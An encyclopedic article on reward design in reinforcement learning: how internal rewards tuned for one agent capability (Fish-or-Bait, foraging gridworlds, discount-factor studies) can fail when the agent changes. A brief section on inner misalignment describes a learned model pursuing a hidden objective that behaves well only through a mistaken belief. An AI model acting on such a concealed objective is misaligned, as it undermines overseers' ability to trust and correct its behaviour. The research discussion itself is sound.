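# Internal Rewards Tuned for One Capability Level That Fail at Another

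## How a designer's goal and an agent's reward can differ

Animals and programs that learn from experience act on internal reward signals, which can differ from the goal they serve. A programmer who wants a robot to find the exit of a building may reward it for entering rooms it has not seen before. Evolution favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and one result is that people like sweet food. Such substitutes help when the agent cannot look far enough ahead, or learn fast enough, to do well by pursuing the real goal directly. The best substitute therefore depends on the agent's limits. If the agent gets more time to learn, a better model of its world or a longer view ahead, a reward that used to help may waste its effort or lead it to act against the goal.

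The formal account of this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that improve their behaviour in response to a numerical signal. At each step the program, called the *agent*, receives an observation, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Its algorithm is designed to maximise the total reward. It can do this by *planning*, which means using a model of the world to predict the results of different courses of action, or by *learning*, which means changing its behaviour based on the results of earlier actions. Many agents do both.

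Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), gives the example of a chess program. The designer wants it to win as often as possible, so the obvious reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss. But this reward arrives only at the end of a game, so a planner may have to search dozens of moves deep before one line of play looks better than another, and a learner has to work out which of its many moves contributed to the result. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen gives feedback sooner, even though taking queens is not the designer's goal.

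Suppose a chess program's reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and a bonus *b* for each queen it captures. A program that searches three moves ahead doesn't reach the end of the game from most positions, so without the bonus all its moves tie at zero. Any positive *b* breaks the ties whenever a queen is within reach, and 0.1 does this as well as 5. For a program that can search to the end of the game, a line that takes the queen and then draws is worth *b*, and a line that wins without taking it is worth 1. If the designer chose 5, this stronger program will take the queen and draw whenever it can't both take the queen and win. It would also gain by letting the opponent promote a pawn to a second queen and capturing that one too. The weak program's games would have given the designer little warning, since in most positions it plays the same moves whatever the size of *b*.

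### The optimal reward problem

In standard practice, a single reward function both measures how well the agent did and steers what it does. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed separating these roles into the *designer's objective*, by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour, and the *agent reward*, which the agent tries to maximise. The designer can then treat the agent reward as a setting, like search depth, and choose the one that gives the best results on the objective.

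Sorg's thesis writes this as an equation. Let *M* be the environment and *G*(*R*) the agent with reward *R* built in. When the agent acts in the environment, the two together produce a history *h*, the full sequence of observations and actions. The designer's return *U*(*h*) scores that history, for instance as the average number of points per step. Let 𝓡 be the set of rewards that the designer is willing to consider. The *optimal reward problem* is then to find

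R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) ], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩.

To evaluate a candidate reward, the designer gives it to the agent, runs the agent in the environment many times, scores each run by the designer's own measure, *U*, and averages the scores. R* is the candidate with the highest average. The score does not include the reward the agent collects. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking queens that takes one in every game but loses every game has a high total reward and a very poor *U*.

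If the set 𝓡 contains the objective itself, R* can never do worse than the objective, because R* is the best member of the set. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the same observation for a version in which evolution replaces the designer. The guarantee applies only to the true optimum, and designers usually have to settle for the best reward an incomplete search finds. It also holds only for the agent, environment and objective in the equation. If a better agent replaces *G*, the guarantee lapses, because nobody has run the search for that agent. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, accordingly includes a method in which an expert keeps revising the reward to suit the learner's current behaviour.

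Much writing on AI safety concerns another gap between designer and agent, one that arises by mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. Sorg instead assumes that designers know what they want. Even then, they may do well to give the agent a goal different from their own, and the later trouble comes from a change in the agent, not from an error in the original choice.

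### Bounded agents

A substitute reward can work better than the designer's objective only if something stops the agent from doing well on the objective directly. A *bounded agent* is one whose limits keep it from behaving optimally when the designer's objective is its reward. It may have too little computing power, memory or learning time, or a faulty model of its surroundings. Sorg points out that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others, so it isn't obvious that a new reward should help. It helps when the agent can achieve the new reward and doing so leads roughly towards the designer's objective, as winning a queen within three moves does for a chess program that cannot see far enough ahead to find checkmate.

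Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that this benefit disappears as the agent's limits are lifted. They compared agents by their scores on the designer's objective. By the guarantee above, a limited agent with its best reward scores at least as high as the same agent with the objective itself as its reward. Neither can score higher than the best behaviour possible in that environment, so a separate reward can add at most the difference between that maximum and the score of the agent rewarded with the objective. With more computation or a better model, the best agent that pursues the objective directly gets closer to the maximum. With no limits, it reaches the maximum, and no other reward can improve on it. The 2010 paper offered this as a conjecture, but in Sorg's thesis it follows from the definitions, because the space of unlimited agents contains every possible rule for turning histories into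 actions, including the best one.

The benefit of a better reward need not decline steadily as agents become more capable. An agent too weak to act on any reward gains nothing from a better one, and Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to peak somewhere between helplessness and full competence.

Their argument is about rewards that the designer chooses anew for each agent. A reward that stays fixed while the agent improves is less likely to work well. At the limit of capability, an agent fully maximises whatever reward it has. Rewarding it for the designer's objective then gives the best possible score on that objective, and any other reward can only match that score or fall short. It matches only if the behaviour that maximises the reward also maximises the objective. *Potential-based shaping*, which adds a reward of a special mathematical form, guarantees this. For other rewards, the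 designer has to check this or hope it holds.

### When a tuned reward fails

Real agents stop well short of that end, so the useful question is what happens between one level of ability and the next. Write *c* for an agent's *capability level*: how far it can plan, how well it can model its world, and how well it can learn in the time it has. (This is a label and not a single number, since an agent may plan deeply with a bad model.) Write J(R, c) for the designer's expected return from an agent of capability *c* with reward *R*, and R*_c for the reward in the permitted set that makes J(R, c) largest. A reward tuned at level *c* **fails** at level *c′* when

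J(R*_c, c′) < J(R_objective, c′).

After the agent's capability changes, the designer would do better to discard the tuned reward and give the agent the plain objective. Capability may also fall, as when a designer tunes a reward on a powerful planner and then installs that reward in a cheaper machine.

Failure is easy to confuse with a weaker condition, in which the agent scores lower with the old reward than it would with a retuned one, so that J(R*_c, c′) < J(R*_c′, c′). Suppose the improved agent would score 50 with the plain objective and 80 with a retuned reward. If it scores 60 with the old reward, that reward is out of date but still better than the plain objective. If it scores 40, the old reward has failed. Every failure also meets the weaker condition, as long as the permitted set includes the objective.

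An agent's score can rise even when its reward is holding it back. If a weaker agent scored 30 and a stronger one scores 40 with the same reward, this looks like progress, and only a run with the plain objective would show that the stronger agent could do better without that reward. Experiments often omit the runs needed to detect this. When Sorg, Singh and Lewis varied how far an agent could plan, they tuned a new reward at every depth, so their results measure how much a well-fitted reward helps at each level but not how a shallow planner's reward would affect a deep planner.

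A reward can still work when the agent changes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce the agent's reward, adjusting it so that agents starting from random behaviour would collect as much task reward as possible over a lifetime of many attempts. They then gave the finished reward to kinds of agents that had not been used in training. Some had their controls reversed, some had four additional diagonal moves, and some used another learning algorithm, Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. The reward still helped all of them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward capturing what to strive for and leaving the agent to find out how.

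This is good evidence that a reward can work for agents other than the one it was tuned for. It is weaker evidence that a reward keeps working as capability rises, since the new agents were different but not much stronger. The learned reward takes the agent's whole history as input. In a grid of empty rooms with a hidden goal, it rewards the agent for visiting new places until it finds the goal, and then for returning to the goal. Because this reward changes with the agent's progress, it is probably less likely to become unsuitable as the agent improves than a fixed bonus for queens.

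### Intrinsic rewards

The queen bonus depends on the state of the board, whereas an *intrinsic reward* depends on the agent's own experience or internal state. It might depend on how badly the agent predicted the last observation, how rarely it has been in a place, or how confident it is in an answer. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as self-generated bonuses that encourage exploration independent of task success. The reward for the task itself, such as a game score, is called the *task reward* or *extrinsic reward*. These terms come from psychology, where Harry Harlow wrote in 1950 about monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no outside reward.

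Singh and colleagues make the distinction differently, by how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success, and conclude that it is a matter of degree. In one of their simulations, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box held food, which the agent could eat only in the single step after it opened the lid, and each meal added one point to the designer's measure. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Of the 54,000 reward functions the researchers tried, the best gave a high reward for having eaten, but it also penalized hunger less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than in other states (−0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes before any food appeared, and had learned the route between them by the time it did. Under some other reward functions, the agent opened boxes even more often but did not stop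 to eat.

An intrinsic reward can also fail to serve its own immediate purpose. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, define intrinsic rewards as ways of assigning value to an agent's experience to guide exploration. They construct a machine whose user must choose, at startup, between learning whether an alarm will ever ring and playing with a display of random digits and colours. With a standard bonus for rare observations and a scoring period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus chooses the display. Because these policies maximise the bonus exactly, poor planning cannot explain the choice. The example compares information gained, not a designer's return, but it shows why an agent that gets better at maximising such a bonus does not necessarily explore more usefully.

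### Inner misalignment

In the optimal reward problem, an outer process judges behaviour and selects the objective that an inner agent pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the same structure inside machine learning. Training selects a neural network by its score on a *base objective*. If the network itself searches for good plans, it ranks them by an objective of its own, and training checks only the resulting behaviour. *Inner misalignment* is a mismatch between that inner objective and the base objective. The main difference from Sorg's problem is that no programmer writes the inner objective down, so a mismatch may go unnoticed.

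One variety, which Hubinger and colleagues call *suboptimality alignment*, depends directly on capability, since the network behaves well only because of some defect in its reasoning or knowledge. Their example is a cleaning robot whose inner objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans and is rewarded in training. It stops cleaning once it understands the world well enough to correct the mistake.

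## A simulated fisher whose best reward reverses with more time to learn

Sorg's thesis includes a small simulation, Fish-or-Bait, in which the best reward for a learning agent depends on how long it has to learn. An agent that lives for 25,000 steps scores best on the designer's objective with a reward that is strongly positive for eating worms and strongly negative for eating fish, but at 26,000 steps the signs of the best reward are reversed.

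The world is a 6 by 6 grid with barriers between some squares. The top right corner holds an endless supply of worms, and the bottom right corner an endless supply of fish. At each step the agent can move one square, pick up a worm or eat, and it can carry only one worm at a time. In the worm corner, eating consumes a worm. In the fish corner, it gets the agent a fish, but only if the agent is carrying a worm as bait. Anywhere else, the agent eats the worm it is carrying. The designer's objective is the agent's total points over its life, with 0.04 for each worm eaten and 1.0 for each fish.

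A fish is worth 25 worms, but it takes longer to get. The two corners are at least five moves apart, so a round trip takes at least 12 steps, including one to pick up the worm and one to eat the fish. An agent that stays in the worm corner can eat 12 worms, worth 0.48 points, in that time. Fishing therefore earns at most about twice as much per step as eating worms.

Fishing is also much harder to learn. Sorg's agent was a Q-learner that kept a table of value estimates, one for each action in each situation, all starting at zero. After each step, the agent moves one estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received plus 0.99 times the best estimate for its new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability 0.1, a setting called *epsilon*, it acts at random. To learn to eat bait, the agent only has to find the worm corner and eat there.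 To learn to fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it to the other corner without eating it, and eat there, all before it has received any reward for fish. It then needs many more trips before the reward for fish raises the estimates for the earlier steps of the route.

Sorg considered rewards that depend only on the agent's hunger. The agent is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished the rest of the time. Sorg tried 39 values between −1 and 1 for each of these states, giving 59,319 possible rewards. The search covered lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000.

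For comparison, Sorg also tested the designer's objective as the agent's reward, with the same constant added at every step. The constant doesn't change how the designer ranks outcomes, but it affects how a Q-learner explores. If it is negative, actions the agent has tried soon look worse than untried ones, whose estimates are still zero, so the agent tries more things. Sorg chose the best constant separately for each lifetime, which makes the objective a fairly strong competitor in this experiment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a similar grid with food and water and found that the objective did very poorly without such a constant.

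### How the best reward changes with lifetime

For lifetimes up to about 12,000 steps, the best reward assigns a small positive value to eating bait and zero to eating fish. The agent needs about that long to learn to catch fish at all, so in a shorter life the value of eating fish hardly matters.

Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to make up for what it lost while learning. The best reward in this range is strongly positive for bait and strongly negative for fish, which keeps the agent in the worm corner. This reverses the designer's order of preference, since the designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. Sorg concludes that an optimal reward can represent different goals from the designer's, rather than the same goals in a more convenient form.

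From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward is strongly positive for fish and strongly negative for bait. The designer still values worms, but an agent rewarded for eating them is likely to eat the one it should be carrying to the fish.

An agent rewarded with the plain objective does better eating bait than fishing until its life is about 40,000 steps long. At that point, the best constant makes the reward for a worm slightly negative instead of slightly positive, which discourages the agent from settling in the worm corner early on. For lives of up to 25,000 steps, the optimal reward beats the objective only slightly, because agents with either reward eat bait. The gap widens sharply at 26,000 steps, when only the agent with the optimal reward fishes. From 40,000 steps, when both fish, the gap stays at roughly 450 points while the total keeps growing, so the advantage per step shrinks as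 the agent's life gets longer. This fits the argument that a separate reward becomes less useful as an agent becomes less limited.

### Keeping the bait reward in a longer life

Sorg compared the learning curves of an agent with the best reward for 25,000 steps (the bait reward) and an agent with the best reward for 26,000 (the fish reward). The agent with the bait reward soon finds the worms and then earns a steady 0.04 points per step. The agent with the fish reward takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, then earns points faster and has overtaken the other by step 26,000. Neither agent can observe how much time it has left, so each behaves the same way at a given step however long its life will be. The curves therefore also show that if a designer keeps the bait reward and gives the agent more time, the agent goes on eating worms.

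These figures allow a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose the agent with the bait reward earns 0.04 points per step from the start, while the agent with the fish reward earns nothing for 12,000 steps and a constant amount per step after that. By step 26,000, the bait-reward agent has 1,040 points. To match that total by then, the fish-reward agent must earn about 0.074 points per step over the last 14,000 steps. That is one fish every 13 or 14 steps, which is plausible given the minimum of 12 and some steps wasted on random actions.

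The table gives the resulting estimates of the designer's return. Up to 26,000 steps, returns for the plain objective are assumed to equal those for the bait reward. From 40,000 steps, they are the estimates for the fish reward minus 450, the gap Sorg measured.

| Lifetime in steps | Bait reward | Fish reward | Plain objective with best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| 26,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
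| 40,000 | 1,600 | 2,080 | 1,630 |
| 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,820 | 2,370 |

The row for 40,000 steps is a check on the method. At that point, an agent with the plain objective is about to switch from bait to fish, so its return should be close to the 1,600 points from bait. The return in the table is 1,630.

At 50,000 steps, an agent with the bait reward scores about 820 points, or 29 percent, lower than one with the fish reward. It also scores about 370 points lower than an agent with the plain objective, so the bait reward has failed by the criterion in the previous section. If random actions make the agent lose a tenth of its worms, these gaps shrink to about 740 and 290 points, but the conclusion is the same. Between 26,000 and 40,000 steps, the bait reward is no longer the best choice but has not clearly failed, because an agent with the plain objective would also be eating bait.

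The agent's score keeps rising at the same rate as before, and the agent is unlikely to correct itself. If it catches a fish through a run of random actions, the negative reward lowers its estimates for the actions that led to the catch, so with more experience it gets better at avoiding fish, the outcome the designer values most.

Giving the fish reward to an agent with less time also lowers the designer's score. In a life of 12,000 steps, the agent would spend almost all its time learning to fish while avoiding worms, so it would end with close to zero points. The plain objective would have earned the designer up to 480.

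The reversal is abrupt because the agent has two quite different strategies, and the better one changes at a particular lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, analysed a simpler case of the same choice. Their agent repeatedly picks one of two levers. One always gives zero reward. The other has an average reward that stays fixed for the agent's life but varies from one life to the next, with a mean of −1 across lives. Trying the uncertain lever therefore loses about one point per pull, however long the agent will live. If that lever turns out to be better, the agent can use it for all its remaining pulls, so the possible gain grows with its lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best number of trial pulls and found a sharp boundary between conditions where the agent should explore and those where it should never try the uncertain lever. When they trained 1,000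 neural networks on a task close to this boundary, some never explored and the others learned to. They trained the whole learning strategy and left the reward unchanged, but they similarly warned that a strategy optimised for one lifetime may not work well for another.

### Whether a longer life makes an agent more capable

The agent that lives for 50,000 steps runs the same program as the one that lives for 25,000. Sorg points out that the lifetime can be treated as part of the designer's objective, which then counts points only up to a certain step, or as part of the environment, which then stops providing food at that step. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, and the agent is the same in both. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, list short lifetimes among the agent limitations that intrinsic rewards compensate for.

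The practical effect for the designer is the same on either reading. Capability here includes how well an agent can learn in the time it has, and an agent can learn to fish and benefit from it in 50,000 steps but not in 15,000. A sceptic could still say Fish-or-Bait shows only that a reward has to suit the task. A better test would keep the task and the lifetime fixed and change something that is clearly part of the agent.

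Sorg did this with epsilon, the probability of a random action. The more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the best reward switched from bait to fish. This is because an agent carrying a worm can eat it by accident. If all six actions are equally likely when the agent acts at random, an agent with epsilon at 0.1 has about an 8 percent chance of eating its worm during five moves, and an agent with epsilon at 0.5 has about a 35 percent chance. Random moves also lengthen the trip, which gives the agent more chances to lose the bait.

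Suppose a designer tunes a reward for a clumsy agent whose life is too short for it to profit from fishing, though long enough for a steadier agent to do so. The search will settle on a bait reward. If the designer then gives this reward to the steadier agent, that agent will eat worms for life when it could have been fishing. With epsilon at 0.1 and a life of 35,000 steps, it would score about 300 points less than with the fish reward, according to the rough model above. This is an inference, since Sorg tuned a new reward for each value of epsilon and did not move rewards between agents. It is also not a failure in the strict sense, because at 35,000 steps the steadier agent would still eat bait with the plain objective. Past 40,000 steps the bait reward would fail outright, provided the first agent was clumsy enough for the designer still to have chosen it.

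In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the same reward functions on different agents. They used a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid with food and water, in which the objective counts the steps on which the agent has just eaten. Drinking earns nothing directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers gave 5,196 reward functions to Q-learning agents and varied the *discount factor*, which sets how much a delayed reward counts. A reward ten steps away keeps 90 percent of its value with a factor of 0.99, 11 percent with 0.8, and about 0.1 percent with 0.5.

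How well a reward suited one agent barely predicted how well it suited another. The reward rankings for factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. One reward earned an agent about 94,000 points over its training with the factor at 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, altered the ranking almost as much, with a correlation of 0.11.

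One comparison by Booth and colleagues meets the strict test for failure. For the most short-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, the best reward was −1 when the agent was hungry, 0 when it was thirsty but not hungry, and 1 when it was neither. For the most far-sighted agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when not, regardless of thirst, which is the designer's objective on a different scale. The far-sighted agent did better with this rescaled objective than with the short-sighted agent's reward. A designer who had tuned the reward for the short-sighted agent and then made the agent more far-sighted would have done better to go back to the objective.

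The discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so it is not a pure measure of ability. Booth and colleagues note that it is formally part of the environment, though in practice designers choose it to suit the learning algorithm. They also tested only one kind of task. Even so, their results and Sorg's suggest that rewards that depend only on whether the agent has just eaten or drunk are more closely tied to the learner they were chosen for than the history-based rewards of Zheng and colleagues are.

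## Foraging agents with limited foresight or faulty models

The rewards in the fishing world depended only on what the agent had just eaten. Sorg and colleagues also tried rewards based on the agent's past actions and how well it had predicted their results. They designed each to make up for a particular limit: planning only a few steps ahead, not seeing where the food is, or having a model that is wrong about part of the world. How long the agent takes to learn matters little in these experiments, because the designer's objective is the long-run average number of worms eaten per step.

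### Planning only a few steps ahead

The world is a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. Walls separate the rows except at the left edge, so the agent must return there to change corridors. One worm lies at the right-hand end of a corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent can always see the worm. The next worm is at most six moves away, and eating it takes one more step. An agent that always takes the shortest route averages one worm every 6.3 steps, or about 0.158 worms per step.

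The agent learns its model by counting. Its estimate of the chance that an action leads from one state to another is the fraction of times this has happened so far. It then values each action by looking *d* steps ahead:

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.99 × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q_{d−1}(s′, a′), with Q_0 = 0.

Here R is the agent reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the estimated chance of reaching state s′ by taking action *a* in state *s*, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The agent computes the values for one step of foresight, uses them to compute the values for two, and so on up to its limit. It takes the action with the highest value, breaking ties at random, and plans again at the next step.

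With *d* = 0, every action is worth zero and the agent moves at random. With *d* = 8, it can always find a plan that reaches the worm. (It needs 8 steps rather than 7 because the reward for a meal arrives one step after the agent eats.) At depths in between, the worm is sometimes too far away for any plan to reach, so all actions tie at zero and the agent moves at random until it gets close enough.

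*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a study of language-model agents, proves that limited foresight can leave a planner with no reward. For any planning depth *k*, the proof constructs a world with a series of choices between a good action and a decoy. Neither action brings any reward for *k* steps, and the good action brings reward only at the next step. A planner that looks *k* steps ahead cannot tell the two apart and may pick the decoy every time. If it broke ties at random, as the foraging agent does, it would still pick the good action about half the time.

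Random movement is a slow way to search because the agent keeps retracing its steps. To make the search more systematic, Sorg and colleagues added a *recency bonus* of 1 − 1/c for each action, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same state. An action earns 0 if the agent repeats it immediately, 0.5 after 2 steps, 0.9 after 10 and 0.98 after 50. Sorg notes that Richard Sutton used a similar bonus in 1990 to keep an agent exploring a world that changed over time.

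The agent reward is a weighted sum of the recency bonus and a term that is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 1 on eating and 0 on recency, the agent reward is the designer's objective. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change which action looks best.

While planning, the agent treats every bonus as fixed at its current value. A plan that takes the same long-neglected action three times therefore counts the full bonus three times, although the bonus would drop after the first. The agent corrects this by planning again after each step with up-to-date bonuses.

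Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at every planning depth from 0 to 9, then compared them with the plain objective over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. Tuning gave no gain at depth 0, because an agent that doesn't plan ignores its reward, or from depth 8, because the plain objective already produced optimal behaviour. The gains were largest at middle depths. In some cases, an agent with a tuned reward did at least as well as an agent with the plain objective that planned two steps further.

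An agent also needs some foresight to use the bonus well. In a later version of the experiment, Sorg adjusted the weights while the agent ran and measured recency mainly by location. Only agents that planned at least four steps ahead came close to the best possible score.

Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights separately at each depth, so they did not test how weights from depth 4 would perform at depth 8. In another of their experiments, the best reward hardly changed with the agent. The task was Acrobot, in which a simulated two-link arm hangs from a fixed shoulder and has a motor only at the elbow. The agent has to swing the tip above a certain height, and the designer wants it to do this 50 times in as few steps as possible. The agent was a Q-learner that divided each joint's angle and speed into bins, and the researchers varied the number of bins. At every setting, the best reward they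 found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. This reward led to better performance than using the designer's objective as the reward, except at the coarsest setting of two bins.

A designer could probably have tuned this reward at one setting and kept it at the others. However, more bins let the agent make finer distinctions but generalise less from each experience, so adding them does not simply make it more capable.

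### An agent that cannot see its food

Sorg and colleagues used the three corridors again with an agent that can plan without limit but sees the worm only when it is in the same square. To do well, this agent would have to remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal, but its model uses only the current observation. If the agent has often found worms at the end of a corridor, the model predicts a fair chance of finding one there on the next visit, even if the agent has just looked.

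With the plain objective as its reward, this agent tends to get stuck checking the same place. Each fruitless visit lowers its estimate a little, but halving the estimate takes as many fruitless visits as the agent's total visits so far. The agent averaged 0.0000086 worms per step, or about two worms in 200,000 steps. An agent moving at random averaged 0.0060, or about 1,200 worms.

The best weights in the search were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency. With these, the agent averaged 0.0745 worms per step, or about one every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of where the worm could still be averaged 0.1153, or about one every 9 steps. Sorg explains that the recency weight has to be so large because the bonus must outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food as well as encourage exploration.

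Suppose a designer now lets this agent see the worm but keeps the weights. Sorg and colleagues did not run this test, so the figures that follow are arithmetic, not reported results. The agent would then be the same as the far-sighted planner in the depth experiment, which behaved optimally with the plain objective. The plain objective, which yielded almost no worms before, would therefore yield as many as possible. By the earlier definition of failure, the old weights fail if they make the agent eat less often than it would with the plain objective.

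They probably would. Suppose the agent repeats each action about every 10 steps while going back and forth for food, and could stretch this to 50 steps by wandering more widely. Its recency bonus would rise from 0.9 to 0.98, which at a weight of 0.989 adds about 0.079 to its reward per step. Eating a worm every 8 steps adds about 0.018 per step (0.147 divided by 8). The agent would gain more than four times as much reward by wandering as it would lose by giving up food.

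The intervals of 10 and 50 steps are round numbers that favour wandering. On the shortest routes, the agent would visit each corridor about once every three meals and so repeat each action about every 19 steps. The longest interval it could sustain is about 45 steps, by cycling through all five actions in all nine squares. With these intervals, wandering adds about 0.03 per step, compared with 0.023 from eating a worm every 6.3 steps. This assumes that the bonus depends only on the square and the action. If each position of the worm counts as a new state, touring the grid between meals still yields about 0.02 per step more than going straight to the food.

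The agent plans as if the bonuses were fixed, so it doesn't compare long-run averages in this way. That probably makes matters worse. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so if it hasn't done this for a long time, it expects a bonus of nearly 0.989 for every future step it spends doing so.

The agent would still eat some of the worms it came across, and it could well score more than the 0.0745 it scored without sight. The higher score would hide the failure from the designer.

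### A model that is wrong in one place

More foresight can also make an agent perform worse if its model is faulty. In another of Sorg's experiments with hidden food, agents rewarded with the plain objective scored lower when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one.

*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar result for a planning system with a learned model. The researchers trained agents for 100,000 steps on four simulated control tasks, then changed only how many steps ahead they planned. The best distance was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, three of the four agents scored between 9 and 86 percent lower than at their usual 6. Errors in the learned model may have built up over the longer plans, and the planner also had to search more possibilities with the same number of samples. The agents were pursuing the task reward itself, so a badly chosen bonus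 did not cause the losses.

Sorg and colleagues designed the Dark Room world to study an agent whose model is wrong in only one place. The worm appears alternately in the top right and bottom right corners. The short route between them passes through a dark room of two squares, one above the other, where the agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both squares. The sensor works everywhere else, and the agent can always see the worm.

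The agent's model predicts its next location from its current reading and its action. In the dark room, the next location also depends on which of the two squares the agent is in. If the agent has left by both sides before, the model gives each exit some probability. An agent rewarded with the plain objective keeps going in and coming out on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. It averaged 0.0138 worms per step, or one every 72 steps.

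To keep the agent away from places like this, Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for model error. After each step, the agent calculates an error for every outcome it had considered possible. The error is 1 minus the predicted probability for the outcome that happened, and the negative of its predicted probability for each of the others. The agent keeps a running average of recent errors for each outcome, and the penalty depends on the square of this average.

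The method separates errors caused by randomness from errors caused by a faulty model. Every move in this world has a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction, so even a perfect model will often mispredict the outcome. Suppose the model correctly gives a move a 90 percent chance of success. The error is then +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 one time in ten, so it averages zero. The running average still fluctuates a little, so its square averages about 0.005. But if the model gives a 50 percent chance to an exit that the agent then uses every time, the running average approaches 0.5 and its square approaches 0.25, about fifty times as large.

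A new agent has a poor model of everything, so this penalty could discourage it from exploring at all. To counter this, the researchers added a novelty bonus of roughly 1/(n + 1), where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for novelty. With these weights, the agent went around the dark room and averaged 0.0895 worms per step, or about one every 11 steps.

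Sorg writes that optimal behaviour would go through the room. An agent could do this if it remembered which side it had entered by, but the foraging agent has no such memory, so it does better going the long way round. Sorg expected an agent with the right memory to cross the room but did not build one. The best agent that kept out of the room averaged 0.0903, and the agent with the tuned reward came within 1 percent of that. Nobody has measured how much an agent would gain by crossing.

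If a designer later gave the agent this memory and kept the reward, new errors in the dark room would average zero, and the penalty would shrink to almost nothing. But the agent updates its record of errors only when it enters the room, which the penalty discourages. It might ignore the shortcut for some time, until random moves had taken it there often enough. By the formula for the running average, about 11 further observations of an outcome would cut the penalty for it by 90 percent.

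A better location sensor would probably solve the problem faster. The two squares would then give separate readings with no history of errors, and the novelty bonus would draw the agent towards them. Sorg and colleagues tested neither improvement.

They tested whether the reward worked in a different world. In the Windy world, a giant fan in the bottom middle square blows the agent away from the worm, and 95 percent of its moves from that square fail. The agent's model misses this connection because it assumes that the agent's next location doesn't depend on where the worm is. With the plain objective, the agent tries to push past the fan and averages 0.0335 worms per step. With a reward tuned for this world, it takes the long way round and averages 0.0806.

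The researchers then swapped the two rewards. The Dark Room reward scored 0.0782 in the Windy world, and the Windy reward scored 0.0896 in the Dark Room, slightly more than the reward tuned for that world. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 made almost no difference in either world. This contrasts with the food-and-water grid, where Booth and colleagues found that a reward that suited one learner often didn't suit another. A likely reason is that the error penalty responds to the agent's weak spots, wherever they are. But Sorg and colleagues changed the world and kept the agent the same, so their result doesn't show that the reward would suit a more capable agent.

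### Bonuses that persist and bonuses that fade

The recency bonus, the novelty bonus and the error penalty change in different ways as the agent gains experience and its model improves.

| Signal | After long experience | When the model becomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recency bonus, 1 − 1/c | Stays high for any action the agent has not taken lately | No change |
| Novelty bonus, 1/(n + 1) | Falls towards zero | No direct change |
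| Model-error penalty | Remains wherever the model is still wrong | Falls almost to zero, once the agent has revisited the place |

The novelty bonus comes from work on how quickly an agent should stop exploring. In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) compared their agent with an ideal learner that accounts for how much each action would teach it. They proved that, with high probability, an agent with a large enough bonus of this form does nearly as well as the ideal learner on all but a limited number of steps.

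An older method used a bonus of 1/√n, which fades more slowly. After 100 tries it is 0.1, while 1/(n + 1) is about 0.01. With the faster-fading bonus, the agent wastes less time exploring but can stop exploring too early. Kolter and Ng proved that for any bonus that fades faster than 1/√n, there are worlds in which the agent has at least a 15 percent chance of falling short of the best behaviour for an unlimited number of steps.

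Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an intrinsic reward should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. A reward that persists changes the problem the agent is solving, so it may draw the agent away from the best behaviour on the task. They recommend bonuses for reducible uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove. The arithmetic for the agent that becomes able to see its food supports their concern, since the recency bonus would keep rewarding the agent for searching after it no longer needed to.

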